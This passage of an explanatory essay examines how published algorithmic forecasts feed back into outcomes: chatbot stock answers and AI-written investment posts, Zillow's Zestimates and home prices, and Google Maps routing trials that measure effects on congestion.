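Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared chatbot answers with share prices directly. They found the link mentioned earlier, between the tone of answers and same-day abnormal returns, in more than 1.7 million stock-related queries on one of China's largest AI platforms. *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets*, an article from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school, adds that returns tended to be higher when answers were positive and users found them useful. The link was stronger when users gave an answer a thumbs-up or shared it.

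Wu Fan, the co-author in Hong Kong, warns against reading this as influence. Wu thinks the AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment", although users who trust its answers might also act on them and together push the price up.

Details in the article support the warning. Users typically get their first idea from the news, and questions surge after earnings announcements and forecasts make headlines. Suppose a company reports good profits at 9 a.m. and its shares rise 4 percent by noon. Users ask about it at 1 p.m., and the chatbot, which can read the same headlines, answers positively. The day's data then pair a positive answer with a high return, even if none of those users buys the stock. The study of tweets about cryptocurrencies had the same problem with daily prices.

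The thumbs-up result could also reflect reverse causation, with people approving of a positive answer because the share has already gone up. Wu and co-authors also found that users stayed engaged when earlier signals had matched the stock's performance, so users seem to approve of signals that turn out to be right, even by luck.

If positive answers cause buying, the effect should be strongest in small companies that many people asked about within a few hours. About 40 percent of users asked only one stock-related question, and 8.5 percent asked more than 20.

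Articles and posts that people write with AI are easier to study than private chats because they are public and dated. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, collected posts about American companies from June 2022 to December 2024 on two sites. Seeking Alpha is a subscription site that pays its contributors and has editors review every article. WallStreetBets is a Reddit forum, known for risky trades and jokes, where nobody reviews posts before publication.

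They used GPTZero, a commercial detector, to estimate the probability that AI had written each text. The average probability rose from nearly zero in November 2022 to a peak of 13.7 percent on Seeking Alpha in late 2023, and to 7.1 percent on WallStreetBets by the end of 2024. The near-zero scores before ChatGPT's launch suggest that the detector rarely mistakes human writing on these sites for AI.

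On Seeking Alpha, a highly bullish AI-written article preceded a return of 0.35 percent over the following week, with no sign of a later reversal. The tone of other articles did not predict returns. A lasting gain is usually taken as a sign that the article contained information. Authors were 22 percent more likely to use AI when they covered a company for the first time in six months, so AI may have helped them find facts about unfamiliar firms. But authors choose when to use AI, and they may use it for companies that few analysts follow. Those companies' stock prices are slow to absorb news, so the article might precede a rise that would have happened anyway.

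On WallStreetBets, by contrast, AI-written posts about a stock preceded unusually heavy trading and higher volatility over the next five days. The odds that the stock would reach a 21-day high rose by 18 percent over those days, and the odds of an extreme jump of this kind rose by 44 percent over the following week. The mood of the posts also carried over into the comments below them.

The estimated probability of AI writing was 44 to 55 percent higher after periods of heavy buying by small investors. A stock that crowds are buying is likely to stay volatile for a few more days whoever writes about it, so at least part of the volatility after AI posts probably comes from excitement that preceded them. To measure the posts' own effect, a researcher would have to compare stocks with equally heavy recent buying, some of which attracted AI-written posts and some only human ones. Even then, whatever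 made somebody write the post might also have moved the price.

The same difficulty applies to automated accounts that publish market commentary, such as aixbt, an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrencies on X. Its posts have exact times, so researchers can compare prices before and after each one. But an account that posts about coins that are already rising will seem to cause the rises, so a controlled study would need posts whose subject or timing was random.

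### An experiment on stock picks

A chatbot company could run that kind of study on its own recommendations. Each week, its researchers would pair stocks that suit a common request equally well, such as two small banks with similar dividends, recent returns and news coverage. A coin toss would decide which stock the chatbot names to everyone who makes that request. Because the choice is random, neither news nor market mood could explain an average difference between the stocks it names and the ones it doesn't.

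The coin toss has to be between stocks rather than between users, because all users face the same prices, as the broker's clients did in the earlier example.

The company would record each answer with its exact time. Brokers' records of orders would show whether purchases of the named stock rose within minutes or hours, and share prices would show whether its return exceeded its partner's. The unnamed stock might lose buyers to the named one, which would exaggerate the difference, so the researchers would need a third group of similar stocks that the chatbot recommends as often as usual during the experiment. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* argues that spillovers between investment funds would make its estimated effect too small, but spillovers between stocks could easily make the estimate in this experiment too large.

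The researchers would have to choose the period for measuring a reversal before seeing any data, say the 20 trading days after the recommendation. Otherwise they could check the price after 5, 10, 20 and 60 days and report whichever fall looked most convincing.

If naming a company raises its price by 1 percent on the first day, and each stock has daily noise of 2.5 points, such an experiment would need about 100 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the jump. If the gain then disappears over 20 days, the same chance of detecting the reversal would require about 2,000 pairs, because the noise builds up over that time. At a multiplier of 1, raising the price of a 500-million-dollar company by 1 percent takes 5 million dollars of purchases, so the chatbot's users would have to spend about 500 million dollars in total for the first test and 10 billion for the second.

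The experiment also raises an ethical problem. If the price rises only because of buying pressure, people who buy at the peak lose up to 5 dollars on a 500-dollar purchase when the price falls back, and anyone who knows the result of the coin toss in advance can profit at their expense. Restricting the experiment to giant companies would protect users but make any effect on the price undetectable. A reasonable compromise is to use large companies, measure only how much people buy, and calculate the price effect on smaller companies from published multipliers.

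Researchers outside the company can do something similar when a provider replaces one model with another. On the day of the switch, they could ask both versions the same questions, with the same news available, and list the stocks that only the new version recommends. If small investors then start buying those stocks, but not the ones that only the old version recommended, the day's news is unlikely to be the reason. Daily logs like those of Carlin and colleagues already contain much of the necessary data, but the researchers would have to query the old version before the provider withdraws it.

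## Zillow's home valuations and sale prices

The Zestimate is the American property website Zillow's estimate of a home's market value. Zillow publishes Zestimates for about 104 million homes, most of which aren't for sale, and anyone can look them up for free. If a home is on the market, its Zestimate appears directly below the seller's asking price, with a range that indicates how uncertain the estimate is. Because each Zestimate is a figure for a particular home, researchers can estimate the feedback coefficient, which they couldn't do with stock tips.

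Much as a human valuer would, Zillow's algorithm estimates a home's value, called the Zestimate, from the prices of similar homes that are for sale or have sold recently. The site shows five to ten of these homes, though the algorithm may use hundreds. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, found that the average sale price of the displayed homes accounted for about 96 percent of the variation in Zestimates in three Pittsburgh-area postcodes. When that average rose by 1 percent, the Zestimate rose by 0.66 to 0.83 percent.

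Zestimates and home prices form a feedback loop. An owner looks at the Zestimate when choosing a listing price. Zillow then uses that price to revise the Zestimate, which buyers see. After the sale, Zillow uses the sale price to update the Zestimates of comparable homes, whose owners may sell next.

Zillow revises its estimates substantially after a home is listed. In Pittsburgh, the average Zestimate rose from about $223,000 just before listing to $249,000 just after, close to the average listing price of $253,000. In March 2022, Zillow reported a median error of 1.9 percent for homes on the market and 6.9 percent for the rest. These accuracy figures are hard to interpret because an estimate that already includes the listing price will naturally be close to the sale price.

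### Algorithm updates as an instrument

*The Impact of Public Information on Housing Market Decisions* finds that the Zestimate at the time of listing helps explain the sale price, how long a home takes to sell and the chance that the seller revises the listing price. This doesn't show that the Zestimate affects those outcomes, because a good forecast would help explain them even if nobody read it.

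Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, looked for times when a home's Zestimate changed without any change to the home. They recorded the Zillow pages of roughly 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh about every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Zillow updated its algorithm in April, June and October 2019, and each time the Zestimates of most homes changed suddenly.

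They had to save the pages at the time because Zillow's graph of past Zestimates shows what the current algorithm would have estimated, which may differ from what visitors saw. Malik and Manzoor describe a home in Boston for which the graph showed a value of 122,000 dollars for 1 January 2020. After an update that February, the graph showed 148,000 dollars for the same date.

Each update changed how much the algorithm added or subtracted for particular features. Suppose the October update raises the Zestimates of brick homes by 4 percent and leaves those of wooden homes alone. If the listing prices of brick homes then rise by 3 percent relative to wooden ones, a 1 percent higher Zestimate raises the listing price by 0.75 percent. Fu and colleagues did this with dozens of features at once. They first predicted each home's Zestimate from its features $X_i$, allowing the weight on every feature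 to change after each of the three updates:

$$\ln(\text{Zestimate}_i) = \lambda_0 X_i + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \lambda_k X_i\,\text{Post}_{ki} + \text{neighbourhood} + \text{city and date} + \epsilon_i$$

Here $\text{Post}_{ki}$ is 1 if Zillow displayed the Zestimate after update $k$ and 0 otherwise. The study then used the predicted Zestimate, instead of the real one, to explain the listing price. Using the updates as the instrumental variable keeps features that the seller knows about but Zillow doesn't, such as a new kitchen, from distorting the result.

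The design assumes that buyers and sellers don't change how they value a home's features at the same time as the algorithm does. If the June update had added value for air conditioning just as hot weather made buyers willing to pay more for it, the estimate of the Zestimate's effect would include the weather's effect. Controls for city and date wouldn't remove the weather's effect, because only some homes have air conditioning. Fu and colleagues argue that tastes change gradually, while the updates are abrupt. They therefore repeated the analysis using only homes listed within about a month of an update, when tastes had little time to change.

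### What the updates did to prices

Across homes listed in 2019, a 1 percent higher Zestimate raised the listing price by 0.733 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.82. Near the updates, the estimate was 0.579 percent. The lower estimate suggests that changing tastes may have inflated the first, but both are large.

Buyers responded much less. With the listing price held fixed, a 1 percent higher Zestimate after listing raised the sale price by 0.081 percent. On a $400,000 home, a Zestimate $4,000 higher would add about $320 to the sale price. This estimate comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas doesn't require sellers to disclose sale prices. Its confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.16 percent.

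The estimated effect on sale prices depends quite a lot on which data Fu and colleagues include, though they call it stable. It falls to 0.054 and is no longer distinguishable from zero when they drop the June update. It rises to 0.181 when they include Zestimates recorded up to five days after listing instead of three.

These numbers come from Fu and colleagues' revised paper, dated June 2023. The first version, *Human-Algorithm Interactions* (2022), used a different instrument, the average Zestimate of comparable homes outside the seller's neighbourhood that Zillow had rarely displayed. A seller or estate agent would probably never have noticed those homes, so their values should affect the listing price only through the Zestimate of the seller's home. This assumption could fail if, for example, demand for large Victorian houses rose across the city, raising the value of both the distant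 homes and the seller's.

The first version reported that a 1 percent higher Zestimate raised listing prices by 0.66 percent and sale prices, for a given listing price, by 0.26 percent. The two versions use instruments with different weaknesses, but their estimates of the effect on sellers' listing prices are fairly similar. For buyers, the first version's estimate of 0.26 is about three times the other version's 0.081 and well outside its confidence interval. Both versions find that higher Zestimates raise sale prices, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

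Malik and Manzoor's estimates, which also use algorithm updates in those three cities, make even the effect on sellers look less certain. They compared similar homes whose Zestimates had been too high or too low, treating the updated algorithm's figure as a better guide to the true value. The two groups' Zestimates differed by 14.2 percentage points and their sale prices by 2.2 percent, so the effect on sale prices was about 15 percent of the difference in Zestimates. Listing prices differed by 1.4 percent, which implies an effect of about 10 percent, or 0.10, compared with the 0.733 that Fu and colleagues found.

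One possible reason is leakage. If Zillow used later listing or sale prices to update its figures for past dates, comparing homes with the same updated value would hide much of the original Zestimate's effect. Malik and Manzoor assume Zillow didn't do this, but they can't check because its algorithm is secret.

### Following an error around the loop

With these coefficients, one can trace what happens to an error. Suppose every Zestimate in an area is 10 percent too high. Sellers respond by setting their listing prices too high by

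$$10 \times 0.733 = 7.3 \text{ percent}$$

Zillow then revises the Zestimates in response to the listing prices. Fu and colleagues put that effect at 0.565, which passes on an error of

$$7.3 \times 0.565 = 4.1 \text{ percent}$$

Buyers see the revised Zestimates and overpay by

$$4.1 \times 0.081 = 0.3 \text{ percent}$$

If the next round of Zestimates copied these sale prices, the error would be about a thirtieth of its original size. It shrinks at every step because each coefficient is less than 1.

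The middle coefficient, 0.565, is probably too high. It measures how closely Zestimates matched listing prices the day after listing, with home features held fixed. The day before listing, when Zillow couldn't have seen the price, the figure was already 0.539. Unless Zillow takes more than a day to process a new listing, most of the 0.565 reflects factors that already influenced both the Zestimate and the seller's price. A lower coefficient would make the error fade even faster.

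A more important problem is that the calculation omits the listing price's own influence on the sale price. Buyers negotiate from the listing price, so asking too much may bring in more money even if no buyer looks at the Zestimate. In the regression that produced the 0.081, a 1 percent higher listing price went with a 0.939 percent higher sale price. Adding that path gives

$$0.3 + 7.3 \times 0.939 = 7.2 \text{ percent}$$

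This is too pessimistic, because a good kitchen raises both the listing price and the sale price, and Fu and colleagues had no separate instrument for the listing price. Malik and Manzoor's 15 percent figure is useful because it covers all the routes from the displayed Zestimate to the sale price. The table shows how a 10 percent error carries through under each assumption. The last step uses their finding that Zestimates rise by 0.66 to 0.83 percent when comparable sale prices rise by 1 percent.

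| How the error reaches the sale price | Error in sale price (percent) | Error in next Zestimates (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Only through the revised Zestimate | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| All routes, as Malik and Manzoor measured them | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Adding the full 0.939 for the listing price | 7.2 | 4.8 to 6.0 |

The error shrinks in all three cases, but in the last case it would take three rounds to fall to between 1 and 2 percent. A round can't be much shorter than the time it takes to sell a house.

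Averaging across comparable homes also limits how far errors spread through later valuations. If the errors in 25 comparable homes are independent and typically about 10 percent, the error in their average is typically about $10/\sqrt{25} = 2$ percent. Only an error that many homes share can spread far, because averaging doesn't cancel it.

### The simulation and the March 2020 test

Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparable homes with a baseline sale price of 100 and a baseline listing price of 102. Each week a few homes came up for sale. After 20 weeks without a disturbance, they raised the Zestimates by an average of 20 percent, with some homes gaining more than others. Listing and sale prices jumped, then returned to the baseline after about 60 weeks. When they instead raised one week's sale prices by 20 percent, the effect disappeared after about 20 weeks.

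Sixty weeks is much longer than the first row of the table would suggest. The simulation calculates new Zestimates from recent listing and sale prices, and the listing prices contain most of the original error. It also adds Zillow's revision to the old Zestimate. A Zestimate that starts 10 percent too high is therefore about 14 percent too high once the home is on the market. The error then shrinks because buyers follow the Zestimate only weakly.

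To test this with real prices, Fu and colleagues used the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. They studied homes that were listed in the four weeks before the United States declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020 and found a buyer after it. Because the sellers had set their listing prices before the shock, the researchers could use the ratio of sale price to listing price to measure how it changed demand. They adjusted the ratio for the features of each home and postcode, then subtracted the same measure for 2019. They used the result to sort postcodes by whether demand at the start of the pandemic was unexpectedly strong or weak.

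The gap in sale prices between the two groups shrank and then reversed, whereas it should have persisted or widened if the loop locked in disturbances. Among homes listed in May and June 2020, sale prices were 4.7 percent higher in the lucky postcodes than in the unlucky ones. The gap was 2.7 percent for July and August, 1.7 percent for September and October, and −2.7 percent for November and December. The gap in listing prices peaked at 4.9 percent in July and August and narrowed to 2.3 percent by November and December.

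The sale prices are decent evidence that the disturbance faded, since the confidence interval for the last gap, −8 to 3 percent, excludes the earlier gap of 4.7 percent. The listing prices are less convincing. Their final interval runs from about −3 to 8 percent, so the gap may have lasted, and the Zestimates just before listing still differed by 4.0 percent at the end, almost as much as in the summer. The test also doesn't compare markets with and without Zestimates. It shows that the loop didn't sustain this disturbance in sale prices, but not how long the disturbance would have lasted without published Zestimates.

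### If trust follows measured accuracy

Malik and Manzoor agree that errors in individual prices gradually fade. But they worry that people may rely on the Zestimate more and more because it looks more accurate than it is.

In their model, buyers and sellers put a weight $\alpha$ on the published estimate and $1 - \alpha$ on their own valuation. This makes $\alpha$ the feedback coefficient. As in the earlier house example, the error that the website measures against sale prices is therefore only $1 - \alpha$ times what it would have been if nobody had seen the estimates. People then use the reported error to decide how much to trust the site:

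$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_e^2 + \hat{\sigma}_z^2}$$

Here $\sigma_e$ is the typical error in people's own valuations and $\hat{\sigma}_z$ is the error the website reports. A smaller reported error raises $\alpha$, which makes the next reported error even smaller.

In Malik and Manzoor's example, people can value million-dollar homes to within about 10,000 dollars on their own. The table shows this example for two algorithms, one with a measured error of 20,000 dollars before publication and a better one with an error of about 14,100 dollars.

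| Round | Weight on first algorithm | Its reported error (dollars) | Weight on better algorithm | Its reported error (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 14,100 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 16,000 | 0.33 | 9,400 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 14,400 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 13,500 | 0.69 | 4,300 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 12,500 | 0.95 | 700 |
| Eventually | 0.50 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first algorithm's reported error falls to half its original level and the better one's falls to zero, but neither has become more accurate. The better algorithm does more damage to independent judgement in the market because people have more reason to trust it at the start.

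Let $R$ be the square of the algorithm's measured error before publication, divided by $\sigma_e^2$. Combining the two rules shows that reliance can settle below $\alpha = 1$ only if $R\,\alpha(1-\alpha) = 1$. Since $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is never more than one quarter, this requires $R$ to be at least 4. If the algorithm's measured error is less than twice people's own, trust therefore keeps growing until $\alpha = 1$. The first algorithm is right on this boundary.

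At that point every home sells for its estimate, and the next estimates are averages of those sale prices, so buyers' real preferences no longer affect either. If a new railway station made homes in one district worth 10 percent more, neither the estimates nor the prices would reflect it. Estimates and prices would match perfectly while both drifted away from what the homes were worth. Malik and Manzoor don't expect a nationwide bubble, since the errors are as likely to be low as high. They also think prices in a badly overpriced district would eventually correct, when owners found they couldn't sell and stopped believing the estimates.

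The two accounts therefore rest on different assumptions about trust. The simulation by Fu and colleagues fixes people's reliance on the Zestimate at the level measured in 2019, so errors keep shrinking. In Malik and Manzoor's model, reliance increases as the reported error falls. If sellers knew the true error and allowed for it, the spiral would stop in this model too, although the reported error could still be too low.

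Some evidence suggests that reliance varies as their formula implies. Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied 120,482 homes sold in the Philadelphia area between May 2017 and May 2019. Sale prices responded to outside shocks to the Zestimate, and people relied on it more when their private information made it harder to agree on a price. This fits the formula, in which a larger $\sigma_e$ means a larger $\alpha$. Yu describes the Zestimate as a public number that buyers and sellers can use to reach agreement. The first version of Fu and colleagues' paper likewise found that listing prices followed the Zestimate most closely in Austin, where sale prices aren't public. The effect there was 0.88, compared with 0.64 in Boston and 0.55 in Pittsburgh.

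Fu and colleagues also found in that version that people responded less to a home's Zestimate when the Zestimates of comparable homes nearby had been far from actual prices. They saw this as a safeguard, because people stop trusting an algorithm that keeps being wrong. But the same behaviour also drives Malik and Manzoor's spiral. If the estimates pull sale prices towards them, people see fewer errors and have less reason to distrust the estimates.

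People's limited reliance on the Zestimate is a better argument against the spiral. Malik and Manzoor cite older surveys in which homeowners' valuations were off by 5 to 16 percent. With a reported error of about 7 percent, their formula gives the Zestimate a weight of very roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The effect they measured on sale prices was about 0.15, so people trust the Zestimate much less than their formula implies. At that level, the reported error is only about 15 percent too small. They account for weaker reliance by adding a factor for people who ignore or underweight the estimate, and with that factor the reported error may never fall to zero.

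They also point to Zillow's June 2021 update. Over the next three months, the average error against sale prices fell from 4.4 to 3.4 percent, but the displayed range widened from 22.7 to 24.7 percent of the home's value. They suggest that Zillow was correcting its earlier overconfidence. That's plausible, but a company can change how it calculates a range for many reasons, and they don't claim that the wider range confirms their model.

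On current evidence, Fu and colleagues' account fits sale prices better. Measuring whether reliance grew over the years would settle the disagreement, but neither paper did this. Researchers could repeat the instrumental-variable estimate after every major update and see whether the effect on sale prices rises as the reported error falls. Zillow could measure the effect directly by adding small random errors to some Zestimates, as Malik and Manzoor suggest, though they expect public scrutiny to make this difficult.

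Reliance on the Zestimate can also increase without people trusting it more. According to UrbanTurf's *A New and Allegedly Improved Zestimate Debuts*, Zillow began using the Zestimate as an instant cash offer on roughly 900,000 homes in 23 markets. An owner who accepted the offer would sell at a price based on the Zestimate, whatever other buyers thought the home was worth. Zillow closed its home-buying business soon afterwards.

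### Overpriced listings and better matches

A valuation error can hurt owners who act on it, even if its effect on the market fades. In *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market*, Chung (2022) found that owners whose Zestimates were too high listed their homes at inflated prices. They later cut those prices by 2 percent, and their homes took three days longer to sell on average. These owners were also more likely to take their homes off the market. The homes that did sell still sold for more than similar homes whose Zestimates were too low.

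One would expect this if sellers follow the Zestimate closely and buyers only slightly. But the sale prices may be higher partly because owners who couldn't find a generous buyer took their homes off the market, which would make overvaluation look more profitable than it was.

Other studies find that homes with high Zestimates sell faster. In Malik and Manzoor's data, homes with Zestimates that were too high sold about four days sooner than those with Zestimates that were too low, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. In the first version of Fu and colleagues' paper, homes sold faster when the Zestimate was just above the listing price than when it was just below. Buyers may see a home listed just below its Zestimate as a bargain, but an owner in a hurry may also choose that price deliberately. These results can fit with Chung's if a high Zestimate attracts buyers at a given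 price but also leads the owner to ask for more. The owners in Malik and Manzoor's data barely raised their listing prices, so the effect on buyers would have been larger.

*Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, published in *Marketing Science*, uses a structural model to find out whether the Zestimate leaves people better off overall. The researchers set rules for how owners and buyers make decisions, fitted those rules to actual sales, and then calculated what would have happened without the Zestimate. The data covered 4,027 properties in 140 Pittsburgh neighbourhoods, according to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes*. On average, the Zestimate raised both sellers' profit and buyers' surplus, which is the difference between what a home is worth to its buyer and what the buyer pays.

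Sellers and buyers can both gain because the Zestimate makes owners less uncertain about what their homes are worth. An owner who has no idea may take the first reasonable offer, while one who is confident that the home is worth $300,000 can wait for a buyer who particularly wants it, perhaps because it's next to a grandparent's house. That buyer pays more but still gets a home worth more to them than the price. NYU Stern notes that Zestimates that are too high can lengthen the sale and ones that are too low can reduce the price, but that the benefit of less uncertainty outweighs both. Poorer neighbourhoods gained more, even though Zestimates are less accurate there, because people there had been more uncertain.

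The welfare estimates treat the Zestimate as a new signal of what a home is worth. If recent sale prices followed earlier Zestimates, some of the apparent information is the algorithm's own earlier output, and the true gains are smaller than estimated. Because average reliance is about 15 percent, the reduction is probably modest.

Malik and Manzoor's concern about individual sellers can hold even if sellers gain on average. In their model, greater reliance on Zillow's estimates always raises a seller's average payoff, because people spend less time and money resolving disagreements about price. But it can also make sale prices less predictable. For example, one home might sell for 20,000 dollars too much and the next for 20,000 too little. Such errors average out for an investor with hundreds of homes, but a family selling its only home may be worse off if it dislikes risk enough, even though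 the average seller gains.

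## Google Maps routes and road congestion

Travel-time forecasts usually push travel times away from what was forecast, whereas Zestimates move sale prices slightly towards the estimate. Drivers switch from the road an app shows as slow to the one it shows as fast, which speeds up the first and slows down the second. This can happen within minutes, while a wrong house valuation takes weeks or months to affect a sale.

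In June 2026 *Nature Cities* published the results of a trial in which Google changed the routes that Google Maps recommended in ten American cities. The trial provides the best measurement so far of how a navigation app affects traffic. Most other evidence comes from simulations, which don't measure that effect.

### Two roads and one app

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to the city centre each hour, either by a main road or by a back road. The trip takes 10 minutes on an empty road, plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. Out of habit, 2,500 drivers take the main road and 1,500 take the back road, so the trips take 35 and 25 minutes. An app then displays those two times, and all its users choose the back road. If a share $s$ of the drivers on each road use the app, the new times are

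$$T_{\text{main}} = 35 - 25s, \qquad T_{\text{back}} = 25 + 25s$$

| Drivers using the app (percent) | Main road (minutes) | Back road (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 25 | 31.3 |
| 10 | 32.5 | 27.5 | 30.3 |
| 20 | 30 | 30 | 30.0 |
| 40 | 25 | 35 | 31.3 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 35.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 50.0 |

When 10 percent of drivers use the app, its forecast is off by only 2.5 minutes and the average trip is about a minute shorter. At 20 percent, the two roads are equally fast. At 40 percent, their travel times have swapped and the average trip is no longer any shorter. If everyone uses the app, the back road takes twice as long as forecast and the main road is empty.

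A better app would account for its own effect on traffic. With 40 percent of drivers using it, it could send 1,100 of its 1,600 users by the back road and the other 500 by the main road. Both roads would then take 30 minutes, and the app could forecast that time correctly. Traffic engineers call this a *Wardrop equilibrium*, in which no driver could save time by switching roads. Finding it requires knowing how many people will follow the app's advice, the same problem that the 1954 reply to Morgenstern left unsolved.

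An app that relies only on the latest travel times can make traffic swing back and forth. In the example where 60 percent of drivers use the app, the main road takes 20 minutes once all the users have switched to the back road. The app then recommends the main road, and all 2,400 users return to it, which raises its travel time to 44 minutes and lowers the back road's to 16. An hour later they all switch again. With 10 percent, this doesn't happen, because the back road is still faster after every user has moved there.

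*Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) also finds, using a two-road model and a simulated road network, that out-of-date information makes drivers overreact and causes congestion. Having fewer drivers follow the advice can prevent this, as can averaging travel times over a long enough period that a brief jam doesn't divert everyone.

The swings also appear in more realistic simulations. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) simulates a two-lane freeway with a stalled car in one lane and a slower bypass beside it. When drivers chose by travel time, traffic on the freeway rose and fell about every 1,000 seconds, roughly the time the jam took to clear, and travel times on the two routes never settled at the same value. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020)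 shows mathematically that widespread use of routing apps can cause such swings, and that making drivers react more slowly can stop the swings.

### Switching a whole city back and forth

As in the earlier motorway example, a trial that randomises individual drivers would miss an app's effect on the roads they share. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem on the internet, where video streams compete for capacity much as cars compete for road space. Netflix had lowered its video quality to relieve congestion during the pandemic. In an ordinary randomised trial, the lower-quality streams got 5 percent less throughput and 5 percent more delay than the rest, as if the change had made congestion worse. But when the researchers applied the change to 95 percent of Netflix traffic on one link and 5 percent on a similar link, the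 first link was less congested and its videos started about 10 percent sooner. Both groups in the ordinary trial had benefited from the freed capacity, so comparing them missed the gain.

A *switchback* experiment avoids this by applying one rule to everybody for a while, then the other rule, and so on. The method comes from agriculture, where researchers gave the same cattle different feeds in turn. According to *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), the ride-hailing companies Lyft and Uber often use it on whole markets because of spillovers. For a city's roads, the simplest estimate is

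$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{days with new rule}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{days with old rule}}$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the average speed of all the traffic. Drivers without the app count too, since they share the same roads.

A single before-and-after comparison also covers everyone, but other changes, such as the start of a school term, can distort it. Choosing the most congested roads for treatment can distort it too, because a road tends to improve by itself after an unusually bad month. A switchback compares the same roads with and without the treatment on alternate days, so the school term and the roads' recovery affect both sets of days about equally.

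Spang and colleagues used their two links to check how much this matters. They combined five days of data, from Wednesday to Sunday, to simulate the results of each design. The before-and-after design switched between Thursday and Friday and got the effect on throughput wrong, apparently because people watch differently at weekends. The switchback design alternated daily, and its confidence intervals contained the benchmark result for every measure. However, five days is very little data, and a switchback would also fail if some other event followed the same schedule.

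### Carryover between days

The main weakness of a switchback is *carryover*, an effect of one day's rule on later days. Jams usually clear overnight, but drivers remember routes. A driver the app sends down a quiet street on Monday may take it again on Tuesday without the app suggesting it.

Suppose the new rule raises speeds by $d = 2$ percent on the day itself and by $c = 0.5$ percent on the following day. If the city kept the rule permanently, speeds would rise by $d + c = 2.5$ percent. If the city alternates the rules daily, every day under the old rule follows a day under the new one and gets the 0.5 percent gain, so the estimate is $d - c = 1.5$ percent. If the city picks the rule by coin toss each morning, the estimate is $d = 2$ percent on average, because days under either rule are equally likely to follow a day under the new one.

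The researcher can recover the full 2.5 percent by keeping each rule for several days and discarding the first day after every switch, known as a *burn-in* period. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) analyses this fix in a model where carryover fades steadily. Halving the error of a standard switchback takes at least eight times as much data without a burn-in period, but only a little over four times as much with one. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes running several switchbacks in sequence to find out how long carryover lasts.

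Longer blocks, however, make it more likely that a week of bad weather falls mostly under one rule, because thirty days contain thirty one-day blocks but only six five-day blocks. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes this as a central trade-off in designing such experiments. Carryover also may not fade steadily. Drivers might try an unfamiliar route for a week and then go back to their old one, and *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns that an effect that rises and then falls can lead to larger errors.

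### The ten-city trial

Arora and Kreidieh describe the trial for Google Research in *The power of collaboration* (2026). In each city, the researchers picked about 100 road segments with recurring bottlenecks or heavy traffic at peak times. Over six months, they alternated daily between the normal version of Google Maps and one that added a penalty to those segments, on top of their travel times, when choosing routes.

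The change affected recommendations only when two routes took nearly the same time. Suppose a driver's usual route takes 20 minutes and an alternative takes 20.5. A penalty equivalent to one minute on the usual route makes the app recommend the alternative, but it wouldn't if the alternative took 25 minutes. Under 2 percent of the trips that Google observed received a different recommendation.

Diverting only a few drivers can help because a driver choosing the fastest route ignores the delay this causes others. For example, a highway and a side route might both take 20 minutes. One more car on the crowded highway would delay each of 3,000 other cars by half a second, or 25 minutes in total. On the side route, it would delay each of 300 cars by a fifth of a second, or one minute in total. Diverting that car would therefore save other drivers a total of 24 minutes without lengthening its own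 driver's trip.

New York's congestion charge provides some evidence for this mechanism. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) used Google Maps data to estimate that the charge raised speeds inside the toll zone by 11 percent. Speeds outside the zone also rose. They attribute the size of the gains to how steeply delays increase with traffic, which means that removing a few cars speeds up the rest a lot.

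In the ten-city trial, the median gain in speed on the targeted segments was about 2 percent, and fuel consumption per distance travelled fell by 0.5 to 1.0 percent. Across all affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 percent, or 0.5 percent during the morning and afternoon peaks. This second figure matters because rerouting could speed up the targeted segments just by moving congestion to other roads.

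Individual drivers save very little time. Driving 2 percent faster saves about 12 seconds on a stretch that used to take 10 minutes, and driving 0.35 percent faster saves about 6 seconds on a half-hour trip.

SFGate, as quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), reports that travel times fell by 0.7 percent and that the diversions worked best in cities where they targeted highways. In Los Angeles, speeds in the targeted areas rose by about 4.6 percent. In Atlanta, according to Arora and Kreidieh, the new routes moved traffic from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region, and traffic on each of those roads rose slightly.

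Estimates of the climate benefit differ. Arora and Kreidieh mention potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per city per year. SFGate reports a total of about 1,000 metric tons a year, equal to the emissions of about 200 vehicles. Even the larger figure is projected from speeds and modelled fuel use, so the speed results are firmer evidence.

### Combining ten cities

Traffic varies so much from day to day that a single city can't reveal an effect of 0.35 percent. Six months contain about 130 weekdays, or 65 under each rule. If average speeds in a city typically vary by 3 percent from one weekday to the next, the standard error of the difference between the two rules is

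$$3 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{65} + \tfrac{1}{65}} = 0.53 \text{ percent}$$

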